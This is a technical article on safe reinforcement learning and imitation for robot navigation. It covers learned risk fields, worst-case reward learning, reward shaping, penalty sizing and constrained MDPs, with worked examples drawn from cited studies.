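The first factor comes from seven videos, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, of a person safely carrying one object around another. Software tracks both objects and records how often they were within each distance d. A small neural network then learns to predict this distribution from the appearance of the two objects, so it can also handle objects that look like those in the videos.

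The second factor, the prior, comes from ChatGPT 5, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe) and gave a reason for each rating, such as spillage or electrocution. The system matches each part of the image to one of 338 object categories and looks up the pair's rating in a table.

The prior adds information about danger that safe videos lack. The videos show how far apart a person kept two objects, but they contain no unsafe handling for comparison. Suppose a cup came within 20 cm of a laptop in half the frames and within 20 cm of a cereal box in half the frames. Based on distance alone, the two objects would look equally risky. If the prior probability of safety is 0.1 for the laptop and 0.9 for the cereal box, the viabilities are 0.05 and 0.45. With the threshold of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used in their robot tests, the robot would have to keep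 the cup more than 20 cm from the laptop but could carry it past the cereal box.

To turn these scores into true probabilities of safety, Bayes' rule would also require dividing by the overall chance that the two objects come within distance d, and estimating that chance would require unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues assume it is the same for every pair and leave it out, so the scores can be used to rank situations but not to calculate the chance of an accident.

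A plain product can also be too cautious. If the prior probability of safety is zero, the viability is zero at every distance, and the robot could never carry the object anywhere. The researchers therefore weaken the prior with distance by multiplying the probability that the pair is unsafe by exp(−0.5d), with d in metres. For a pair with a prior of zero, the second factor then reaches 0.1 at about 21 cm, so the robot must stay at least that far away but can carry the object beyond that distance.

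In 16 robot experiments, 14 people rated how risky each path looked, which gave 224 ratings per method:

| Method | Best rating | One of the two best ratings |
|---|---|---|
| risk field with a standard path planner | 134 | 196 |
| human operating the robot | 62 | 191 |
| diffusion policy, trained to imitate | 14 | 29 |
| vision-language-action model, fine-tuned to imitate | 13 | 31 |

The two imitation methods learned from about 30 demonstrations by a human operator. They may have scored lower partly because of the planning, since the risk field was used with a planner that explicitly keeps a set distance from objects. The ratings also measure how safe a path looks to people, not how often something goes wrong, so they won't reveal a danger that both the language model and people miss.

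### Plan for the worst reward that fits

If better evidence isn't available, the planner can account for the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a direct route crosses one cell of unfamiliar ground. Under most of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the cell is ordinary ground, but under some it is a hazard with a contrast of 10. A detour around it has a loss of 2.

| Reward for the unfamiliar cell | Probability | Total for the direct route | Total for the detour |
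|---|---|---|---|
| same as ordinary ground | 90% | −1 | −3 |
| hazard with a contrast of 10 | 10% | −11 | −3 |
| average | | −2 | −3 |
| worst case | | −11 | −3 |

The direct route has an average reward of −2 and a worst case of −11, while the detour scores −3, so a planner that uses the average goes straight across and one that uses the worst case goes round. CVaR lies between the two because it averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 20%, the hazard accounts for half of the outcomes, so the direct route scores −6 and the planner goes round. Over the worst 60%, the direct route scores about −2.7 and the planner crosses.

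In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) developed the worst-case version for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They keep every set of weights between −1 and 1 under which the expert's policy is within ε of optimal. They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case value across these sets of weights, which they call the maxmin policy.

The maxmin policy may differ from the expert's. In one example, the expert takes a route worth 100 under one plausible reward and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. Apprenticeship learning follows the expert, but the maxmin policy takes the second route because its worst result is 90, compared with 70 for the expert's route.

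The algorithm alternates between policies and rewards because there are too many of each to compare them all. In each round, it finds the best policy for the sum of all the weights chosen so far and the worst weights for all the policies chosen so far, adding a little random noise each time. The final policy picks one of these policies at random. Its shortfall from the true maxmin value shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to settle after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer in 2018.

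In the main test, the expert gave demonstrations on a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also contained a fifth type. The demonstrations did not constrain the fifth type's weight, so the worst case was the lowest value allowed, −1. The maxmin policy avoided this terrain completely, while a baseline that gave it a random weight between −1 and 0 often crossed it. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the maxmin agent kept further away from the terrain but still occasionally slipped onto it.

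The fifth terrain had its own feature, so the agent could tell it was new. Worst-case planning would not help with a hazard that has the same features as safe ground.

### An average can be cautious too

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) tested a form of caution that needs less computation and produces a single reward before the robot sets off. A person drove a simulated robot through part of a village, almost entirely on asphalt. The test area also contained mud, which was absent from the demonstrations.

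Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL gave asphalt a weight of 0.567, grass −0.304 and mud exactly 0. No training step had changed mud's weight from its starting value, so the robot preferred mud to grass.

The cautious method allows four possible weights for each terrain (−2, −1, 0 and 1), which gives 64 possible rewards, and calculates how probable each reward is given the demonstrations. It measures the uncertainty about each terrain's weight by its entropy, scaled from 0 for certainty to 1 for a uniform distribution. If the entropy is at least 0.99, the terrain gets the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it gets its average weight.

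| | Maximum-entropy IRL | Cautious, uniform prior | Cautious, informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| time in mud, route 1 | 31% | 21% | 6% |
| time in mud, route 2 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| time in mud, route 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| path length, route 1 | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| path length, route 2 | 267 | 436 | 431 |
| path length, route 3 | 465 | 455 | 493 |

Each figure is an average of five runs. The robot spent much less time in mud, but its path was about 60% longer on the second route. On the other two routes, it travelled little or no extra distance with the uniform prior.

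A large part of the caution came from the choice of possible weights. With equal odds on −2, −1, 0 and 1, unseen terrain starts with an average weight of −0.5. If the researchers had allowed −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead, it would have started at +0.5. The worst-case rule didn't cause the caution, because it never applied. The entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and lower with the informed one, so mud got its average weight in both cases (−0.687 and −1.253).

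Using the worst-case rule more often would have caused a different problem. Ellis and colleagues report that, with the uniform prior, lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2, since the entropy for grass was 0.974. The robot would then have had no reason to prefer grass to mud, although the demonstration area contained grass but no mud.

### Hazards that only sometimes cause harm

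So far, the learner has been uncertain about a fixed reward. The reward itself can also be random, as with a patch of ice where most crossings are fine and a few end badly. A cautious expert will then avoid the less reliable of two places even if their average rewards are the same.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) presents a method that learns a distribution of rewards for each state and action. On a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, one with a variable reward, a risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in 9 of 10 runs. From those runs, the method recovered both goals and the variability of the unreliable one. Bayesian IRL found the average rewards reasonably well but missed the variability.

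They then tested the method on simulated robots with occasional large penalties. For example, a running robot called HalfCheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points whenever it exceeded a speed limit. The policy maximised CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes. After ten demonstrations, it scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert, 2,828 for copying the expert's actions and 1,259 for an earlier IRL method based on average rewards. These scores measure total reward, so they don't show directly how often the robot broke the speed limit.

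The user still has to assume a level of risk aversion for the expert. An expert might avoid a place because its reward is low on average or because its reward is variable, and Wu and colleagues do not claim to recover a unique reward. They found that the exact level assumed mattered little as long as it was not too far from the expert's real one.

### The cost of avoiding unfamiliar ground

One objection to worst-case planning is that most unfamiliar things are harmless, so an agent may avoid them needlessly. This happened in Huang and colleagues' own cart-pole experiment, which added a blue zone to the left of the track's centre and a yellow zone to the right. The first expert had encountered only the blue zone, which was harmful, and kept away from it. An agent that learned from this expert avoided both zones and stayed in a narrow strip near the centre, even though the yellow zone was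 worth two extra points for every step spent there.

A worst-case planner can lose the goal as well as a bonus. If every route to a goal worth 10 crosses a strip of unfamiliar ground that could be worth −20, the planner will never set off. The grid experiment provides little evidence about this problem, because Huang and colleagues chose maps on which the agent could reach the goal under every reward in the set.

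They reply that the caution lasts only until someone provides evidence. When they added a second expert who moved freely through the yellow zone, the agent began to use the zone as well. This works because even one expert who enters the zone without a large loss rules out the worst rewards for it. Active queries also become more valuable, since the user can ask specifically about the ground the planner is avoiding.

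Whether to ask for a demonstration depends partly on how many runs will benefit from it. Suppose the detour loses 2 units of reward on every run, the ground has a 90% chance of being harmless, and asking for a demonstration is equivalent to losing 50 units. Asking saves 1.8 units per run on average, so the savings exceed the 50 units after 28 runs. For a single trip, taking the detour is better.

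An agent can also use a prior like the one from ChatGPT to classify some unfamiliar objects as safe without a demonstration, but then its safety depends on the prior being right. If the possible harm is severe and irreversible, it is better to ask someone who knows the area.

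## Adding a penalty by reward shaping

Once someone who knows the area has pointed out a hazard, the simplest remedy is to edit the learned reward so that the agent loses reward there. People call this reward shaping, but the term covers two practices. Potential-based shaping returns the lost reward when the agent leaves the hazard, so it can change how fast the agent learns but not which policy is optimal. A penalty changes the task because the lost reward is never returned. If the learned reward doesn't distinguish a hazard from its surroundings, only a penalty, of the two, can make the agent avoid it.

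### Why potential-based shaping gives no protection

The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy for any choice of Φ. They also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change except a positive linear transformation (such as doubling every reward) may make a worse policy look optimal.

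The proof of the first result only requires adding up the extra rewards along a run from s₀ to s_N, with discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last term shrinks to zero as the run gets longer if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument also holds when moves are random, because the terms cancel in every possible run.

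Suppose a designer tries to keep an agent out of a hazard by giving the hazard cell a potential of −10 and every other cell a potential of 0, with γ = 0.99. Entering the hazard earns 0.99 × (−10) − 0 = −9.9. Leaving on the next step earns 0.99 × 0 − (−10) = 10, which is worth 9.9 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel exactly. Staying inside doesn't change the total either. Each extra step there earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, and for an agent that never leaves, these discounted rewards add up to 9.9. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the positive shaping rewards that single moves around a loop can earn are commonly misread, and that no policy can raise its total return by looping.

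On the six-cell grid, where γ is 0.9, a learned reward with no contrast makes the straight route worth 6.2 and the detour 3.12. With a potential of −10 on the hazard, the agent loses 9 on entering it and regains 9, after discounting, on leaving, so the straight route is still worth 6.2. A penalty of 10 that the agent doesn't regain on leaving lowers the straight route's value to −2.8, so the planner takes the detour.

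Potential-based shaping can still help during training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect as starting the learner with different Q-values, its estimates of how much reward each action will eventually lead to. With a potential of −10 on the hazard, the learner starts with low estimates there and may enter it less often at first. This effect fades as the estimates improve. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that reports of faster learning come mostly from grids and other small problems, and that most successes in robotics have used direct shaping rewards, which lack potential-based shaping's guarantee.

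### When the hazard ends the run

The cancellation leaves a term for the final state, γ^N Φ(s_N), which matters if a run can end in different states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the agent earns 990 for entering the first and 109.9 for entering the second, so it picks the worse one. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a time limit.

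If falling off a cliff ends the run and the cliff has a potential of −10, the agent loses 9.9 and never gets it back. The shaping then deters the agent, but only because it acts as an ordinary penalty. Following Grześ's rule and setting the cliff's potential to zero removes the deterrent. Without the rule, shaping can also make a cliff attractive. If the potential rises towards the goal, an agent that falls off right beside the goal keeps nearly all the bonus it has built up.

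A hazard that ends the run may need a penalty even when nothing else draws the agent towards it. Suppose each ordinary cell has a reward of −1, the goal has a reward of 10, and the agent has to pass through 15 ordinary cells to reach it, for a total of −5. If the agent steps straight into a pit with no contrast, it gets −1 for the start and −1 for the pit, and the run ends with a total of −2. The agent will prefer the pit unless the penalty exceeds 3. If it has to pass through 50 ordinary cells to reach the goal, the penalty has to exceed 38.

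### How large the penalty has to be

Let h be the penalty for each entry into a hazard that otherwise looks like ordinary ground. To stop the agent from crossing the hazard directly, h must exceed the detour loss, as the contrast had to earlier. Keeping the agent away from the hazard's edge usually requires a larger h.

Suppose a narrow path runs beside the hazard for 5 steps, with a 5% chance of slipping in at each step, and a wide path earns 2 less reward before penalties. If the agent climbs out after a slip and carries on, it enters the hazard 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 times on average. The expected penalty on the narrow path is then 0.25h, and the planner takes the wide path only if 0.25h is more than 2, so h must exceed 8. If the first slip ends the run, the chance of entry is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, and h must exceed 8.8. This threshold is lower if the agent would also lose reward by not reaching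 the goal.

| Chance of slipping at each step | Expected entries in 5 steps | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 8 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 400 |

When the agent is less likely to slip at the edge, it takes a larger penalty to keep it away, but the agent should keep away only if entering the hazard is really that bad. With a 0.1% chance of slipping, the wide path is worth taking only if an entry is at least as bad as losing 400 units of reward, and safe demonstrations rarely show whether it is.

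The penalty also makes the planner switch abruptly between paths. When h is just below 8, the planner takes the narrow path and has a 22.6% chance of slipping in at least once. Just above 8, it takes the wide path and has no chance of slipping in. At exactly 8 the two paths tie, so any mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the narrow one. No value of h therefore ensures an intermediate risk, such as a 10% chance. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, conclude from a similar example that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

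Their main result is more favourable to penalties. If each move has only one possible outcome, and there is a limit on how long an agent that can no longer avoid failure can postpone it, then every penalty above some finite size produces a policy that is optimal among the safe ones. Their example is a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was for resting at the right distance, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite earned 1 for being near that distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect the reward while moving too fast to avoid failure, and the discount factor of 0.6 shrank the delayed penalty. If failure were eight steps away, a penalty of 111 would be worth only 1.9 when the satellite chose its move.

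*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for a sufficient penalty, where the agent is stuck in the unsafe state and loses C at every step from then on:

C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and H is the longest time for which an agent can delay a failure it can no longer avoid. With rewards from −1 to 10 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed 2.2 if H is 1 and 21.5 if H is 10. Because of this kind of dependence on H, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. For a car sliding towards a pit, that is the top of the slope.

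These guarantees don't cover maps with random moves, such as Zhou and Li's grid. When every policy carries some risk, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy.

### A penalty tuned on one map

A designer who tests the two paths above and chooses h = 8.5 has a penalty that works on that map. On a map where the wide path yields 4 less reward than the edge path, h must exceed 16. If the difference is still 2 but the chance of slipping drops to 2%, h must exceed 20. In both cases, an agent trained with h = 8.5 walks along the edge again.

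In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in simulated buildings. Their controller chose heating and ventilation settings every five minutes, using a model to predict the next temperature in each zone. One version minimised energy cost and emissions but was required to keep temperatures within a comfort band. The other added a penalty for each degree outside the band. They compared the two on 30 training scenarios and on 48 unseen buildings. The scores combine comfort, energy cost and emissions, and lower is better.

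| Treatment of the comfort band | Training scenarios | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| constraint | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

The best weight in training, 10,000, scored on average 3.9% worse than the constraint on the unseen buildings. It was more than 1% worse in only 6 of the 48 buildings, but 11.6% worse in Phoenix. The next lower weight was 7.5% worse than the constraint in training and 379% worse on the unseen buildings. A weight of 100,000 matched the constraint on both sets, so in this experiment the designer could have solved the problem by choosing a much larger penalty.

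### A penalty that is too large

If the agent can't do its task without some risk, a huge penalty can keep it from trying. Suppose the narrow path is the only way to the goal and, before counting slips, taking it is worth 1.5 more than staying put. With 0.25 expected entries, the agent will set off only if h is below 6. But h had to exceed 8 on the map with a wide path, so no single penalty makes the agent take the wide path on that map and still reach the goal on this one.

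An agent that learns by trial and error may respond to a large penalty by giving up on the task, even when a safe solution exists. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a simulated robot had to press a button, and the researchers deliberately set the penalty for collisions much too high. This led a method called Domino to avoid the button altogether, with returns near zero. The researchers' own method, which started from movements that already earned high rewards, still solved the task under the same penalty.

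*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) reports a similar failure for agents that had to collect data and then reach set locations. Agents with a large fixed penalty for failing did worse than agents with no penalty, averaging 105.8 steps rather than 27.8 over 30 trials per method. Agents whose penalty adapted during training averaged 18.1. However, the paper tests only one kind of task, and the penalty was for an unfinished job rather than a hazard.

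Large penalties also make the learning signal noisier, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. Suppose a policy enters the hazard in 1% of runs. With h = 100, the average penalty is 1 per run, and 99 runs are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 1. With h = 1,000, the same standard error takes 9,900 runs. Most short batches would contain no entry, and an occasional one would contain a penalty that far outweighs every other reward.

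### Rescale the penalty with the reward

A learned reward has no natural scale, so a penalty that works before retraining may fail afterwards. If the new reward is the old one multiplied by 10, the wide path loses 20 more reward instead of 2, and h must exceed 80. It is just as easy to set the penalty too high. The apprenticeship-learning run on the six-cell grid gave ordinary cells a reward of −0.09, so a penalty of 8 would be as bad as 89 ordinary steps.

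A simple precaution is to define h relative to the learned reward, for example as five times the loss from a standard two-step detour, and recalculate it after every fit.

The same applies when the software multiplies a hazard's cost by a separate coefficient. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) tested this on FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, where the agent had to explore as widely as possible. When the researchers lowered the cost of a hole, they needed a larger coefficient to get similar results. Their theory had suggested that the coefficient would depend strongly on the accuracy they wanted, but in the experiments it depended more on the scale of the cost.

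### Fixed penalties against constraints in training

A constraint sets a limit on violations instead of a fixed penalty for each one. Many learning algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it.

Chen and colleagues also trained agents by trial and error in their simulated buildings. The fixed penalty was the comfort weight from the challenge's own score, about four times what their planner would have needed in the training buildings, but agents with this penalty still failed to learn to keep the temperature within the band. Agents with a filter that corrected each action before it took effect kept it there from the start, but agents with an adaptive penalty overtook them with longer training. The evidence is thin, with two or three training runs per method, but it suggests that a penalty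 large enough for a planner can be inadequate for an agent learning by trial and error.

A fixed penalty can work in training, though. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk forward without tilting too far. When trained for speed alone, it tilted by more than 30° and had an estimated violation probability of 0.85. A fixed penalty kept it within the limits throughout learning. With an adaptive method called ROGER, it had almost no violations and finished with about the same reward for speed as when trained for speed alone.

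*OSIL* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive penalty coefficients for imitation from recorded runs, trying five values of each from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a simulated navigation task. Adaptive coefficients consistently led to safer policies over five random seeds, but their results also depended on the value chosen.

Average violations can hide an important difference between methods. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game, under rules such as not killing harmless animals. They carried out 183 training runs of a billion steps each. Their methods included fixed penalties of various sizes, a Lagrange multiplier that limited the average number of violations, and an objective that counted the game reward only while an episode stayed within its own budget. All of them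 offered the same trade-off between average reward and average violations. But when the researchers compared agents with similar average rewards and a budget of one violation, the worst tenth of episodes differed:

| Training method | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|
| budget for each episode | 1.04 |
| limit on the average | 1.14 |
| fixed penalty | 2.20 |

A fixed penalty subtracts the same total for two violations in one episode as for one violation in each of two episodes, so it doesn't particularly discourage episodes with several violations. The per-episode objective gives the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in the score of the episode so far. These rewards telescope like the shaping rewards above, but the final score stays in the total, so the objective changes the task.

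### When a penalty is the better choice

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or above, a jump much like the switch between the narrow and wide paths. An adaptive multiplier reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, and accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest coefficient that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. The test also involved ordinary classification, where data is plentiful and a mistake in training harms nobody.

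Their argument about accountability applies more directly to hazards. Anyone reading the specification can see if a team raises the allowed chance of entering a pit from 1% to 5%. Lowering h from 40 to 8 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

Penalties have practical advantages, however. The designer only has to subtract a number from the reward, and any planner or learning algorithm can use the new reward without modification. The designer doesn't always have to tune the number by hand. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a penalty that minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states, estimates that penalty during training, and reports fewer violations than earlier methods on continuous control tasks.

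A penalty can also describe the problem better than a constraint does. When Chen and colleagues rescored their buildings with very little weight on comfort, the best penalty beat the constraint by up to 28%, because the constraint still enforced comfort that was no longer worth what it took to maintain. Similarly, if mud takes ten minutes to wash off, a driver can weigh those ten minutes against the length of the detour. But if a pit would destroy the vehicle, the owner may find it easier to say how small the chance of falling in has to be than to choose a penalty.

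## Limiting the probability of entering a known hazard

If an owner can specify the highest acceptable probability of falling into a pit, they can give the planner that limit directly instead of converting it into a penalty. Someone first has to mark which states are dangerous. The planner then tracks entries into those states separately from the reward and looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays within the limit.

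### Separate totals for reward and cost

The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, it adds a cost function c and a threshold d to an ordinary Markov decision process. Here the cost is 1 for each entry into a hazard and 0 otherwise. If J_r(π) is the expected discounted reward of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected discounted cost, the problem is to

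maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The usual way to solve it is to combine both totals in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The solution is the policy that maximises this expression when the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is set to make that maximum as low as possible. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes the policy score lower than any policy within the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that for any fixed λ, this is an ordinary reward problem with reward r − λc, so existing planners can solve it. The multiplier is therefore a penalty per entry whose size is determined by the limit.

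On the earlier map, a narrow path skirts the hazard with 0.25 expected entries, while a wide path has no entries but earns 2 less. An agent that takes the narrow path with probability p has 0.25p expected entries, so if the limit is 0.10 expected entries, without discounting, p can be at most 0.4. The narrow path earns more, so the best policy takes it 40% of the time and the wide path otherwise. On average, this policy earns 0.8 more than always taking the wide path.

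To find the multiplier, measure rewards relative to the wide path:

L = 2p − λ(0.25p − 0.10) = (2 − 0.25λ)p + 0.10λ

If λ is below 8, the best choice is p = 1, and L = 2 − 0.15λ. If λ is above 8, the best choice is p = 0, and L = 0.10λ. The maximum of L over p is smallest at λ = 8, where it is 0.8, the same as the 40% policy earns. This value of the multiplier is the penalty at which the agent is indifferent between the two paths.

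### What a fixed penalty can't express

As explained earlier, no fixed penalty ensures an intermediate risk on this map. The limit does, because it rules out skirting more than 40% of the time, and skirting less often would earn less reward.

The limit also keeps its meaning when the map or the scale of the reward changes. The table compares a limit of 0.10 with a penalty of 8.5, which works on the original map:

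| Change to the map | Skirting under the limit | Multiplier | Expected entries with a fixed penalty of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 8 | 0 |
| wide path earns 4 less instead of 2 | 40% | 16 | 0.25 |
| chance of slipping is 3% instead of 5% | 67% | 13.3 | 0.15 |
| all rewards are ten times as large | 40% | 80 | 0.25 |

In the last three rows, the agent with the fixed penalty always skirts the hazard and exceeds 0.10 entries. The planner with the limit has to calculate a new multiplier each time, but the designer doesn't have to change anything. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models, also objects that training with a fixed penalty can still favour a high-reward run that exceeds the safety limit.

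A limit on the average also has a drawback. In the 40% of runs where the agent skirts the hazard, it still has a 22.6% chance of slipping in at least once. An owner who finds this random choice of path unacceptable can require a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. On this map, that leaves only the wide path, so the agent gives up the extra 0.8.

### Training can overshoot the limit

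A learning algorithm usually finds the multiplier by adjusting it after each round, like the adaptive penalties described earlier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(expected entries − 0.10))

Suppose the step size η is 3, λ starts at 0, and the agent finds the best path for the current λ in every round. Each round in which the agent skirts the hazard raises λ by 0.45. The agent skirts it for the first 18 rounds, entering it two and a half times as often as allowed. By then λ has reached 8.10, so the agent switches to the wide path and λ falls by 0.30. After that, λ cycles through 8.10, 7.80, 8.25, 7.95 and 8.40.

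The agent skirts in two of these five rounds, so it averages exactly 0.10 entries over the cycle. But no single round produces a policy that skirts 40% of the time. If training stops when λ is 7.80, the user gets an agent that always skirts.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study this problem in language-model training, where developers normally deploy the last model rather than an average of all the models from training. They use a simple two-variable game to show that ordinary updates can spiral away from the solution even though their average converges. To damp this oscillation, they predict the next step before making each update. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if the method can adjust the probability of every answer freely. For a neural network, they prove only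 that it ends up near the best policy, within a distance that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. The proof also assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with some margin.

Another advantage of their setting over the two-path map is that the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the best policy changes gradually with λ instead of switching all at once. On the two-path map, an agent that follows the exponential choice formula with β = 1 would skirt in 40% of runs at a penalty of 9.6. A fixed penalty can therefore produce an intermediate risk in such an agent, but the designer would have to find a new penalty for every map.

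### State the limit as a probability

Expected discounted cost differs from the probability of entering a hazard because it counts repeated entries separately and gives less weight to later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that enters the hazard once in every run, at step 22, has an expected cost of 0.098. It would satisfy a limit of 0.10 even though its probability of entering the hazard is 1. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by constraining the undiscounted probability of reaching a state.

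Zhou and Li also limit this probability, within a fixed number of steps. They write the limit in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about random systems:

P≤p* [ true U≤t unsafe ]

The U stands for "until". A run satisfies φ₁ U≤t φ₂ if φ₂ becomes true within t steps and φ₁ holds at every step before that. Here φ₁ is "true", which always holds, so the part in brackets only requires the run to reach an unsafe state within t steps. The whole formula means that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within t steps is at most p*.

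In the earlier three-state example, the probability of entering the hazard was 19.6% within three steps and 21.8% within four. That policy meets a 20% limit if t is 3 but not if t is 4, so the designer has to choose t to match how long the agent will operate.

The same logic can also express the task. For example, P≥0.9 [ not unsafe U≤64 goal ] requires the agent to reach the goal within 64 steps without entering an unsafe state in at least 90% of runs. An agent that never leaves its starting cell satisfies the safety formula but violates this one. Zhou and Li use only the safety formula and rely on the demonstrations to teach the task.

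### Learn, check and correct

Their algorithm, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning, alternates between learning a reward and checking the resulting policy. The user supplies a policy that already satisfies the limit. This policy is the first member of a list of safe candidates. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. **Learn.** Ordinary apprenticeship learning produces a policy from the demonstrations.
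2. **Check.** A model checker calculates the policy's entry probability. If this is within the limit and the policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, the algorithm returns the policy. If the policy is safe but not close enough, it joins the list of safe candidates.
3. **Generate a counterexample.** If the policy is unsafe, another program finds a smallest possible set of paths into the hazard whose probabilities add up to more than p*.
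4. **Adjust k.** The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitating the expert counts compared with avoiding the counterexamples. It starts at 1. After an unsafe policy, it moves halfway towards its lower bound, which is initially 0. After a safe one, its current value becomes the new lower bound and k returns to 1.
5. **Separate.** The algorithm finds new reward weights w, computes the best policy for them and goes back to step 2.

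In the three-state example, the probability of entering the hazard is 10% at the first step, 6% at the second and 3.6% at the third. If the limit is 15%, the paths that enter the hazard at the first and second steps form a counterexample because their combined probability is 16%.

The new weights maximise the smallest value, over the safe candidates and counterexamples, of

k × w·(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k) × w·(μ_π̃ − μ_cex)

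where the length of w is at most 1. The first part is the expert's lead over a safe candidate π. The second is the lead of a safe candidate π̃, which may be a different one, over the paths in a counterexample. When k is 1, only the first part remains, and the method is ordinary apprenticeship learning.

The earlier example with a goal feature and a hazard feature shows why k may have to decrease substantially. The expert accumulates 60 on the goal and 0 on the hazard, while a policy that cuts through the hazard accumulates 61 and 1. With a tolerance of 10, ordinary apprenticeship learning could accept the second policy. Now suppose the safe starting policy stays put, with totals of 0 and 0, and the counterexample paths have totals of 0 and 0.8 because they end in the hazard before reaching the goal. The weights then point in the direction (60k, −0.8(1 − k)).

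| k | Goal weight | Hazard weight | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | cuts through the hazard |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | −0.01 | cuts through the hazard |
| 1/64 | 0.77 | −0.64 | cuts through the hazard |
| 1/128 | 0.51 | −0.86 | goes round |

Cutting through the hazard adds 1 to both the goal and hazard features, so the planner goes around only when the hazard weight is larger in magnitude than the goal weight. At k = 1/2 the hazard has little effect because the goal totals are so much larger, but the repeated checks lower k until the hazard weight is the larger one, which takes seven halvings. The policy then passes the check and matches the expert, so the algorithm stops.

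### Why the result is always within the limit

Zhou and Li prove that the final policy satisfies the limit and that its feature expectations are at least as close to the expert's as those of the safe starting policy. This follows from the two ways the algorithm can end. It can return a policy that has just passed the check and is within ε of the expert, or it can stop because k is too close to its lower bound and return the candidate closest to the expert. Every candidate has passed the check, and the starting policy is one of them, so the closest candidate is safe and no further from the expert than the starting policy.

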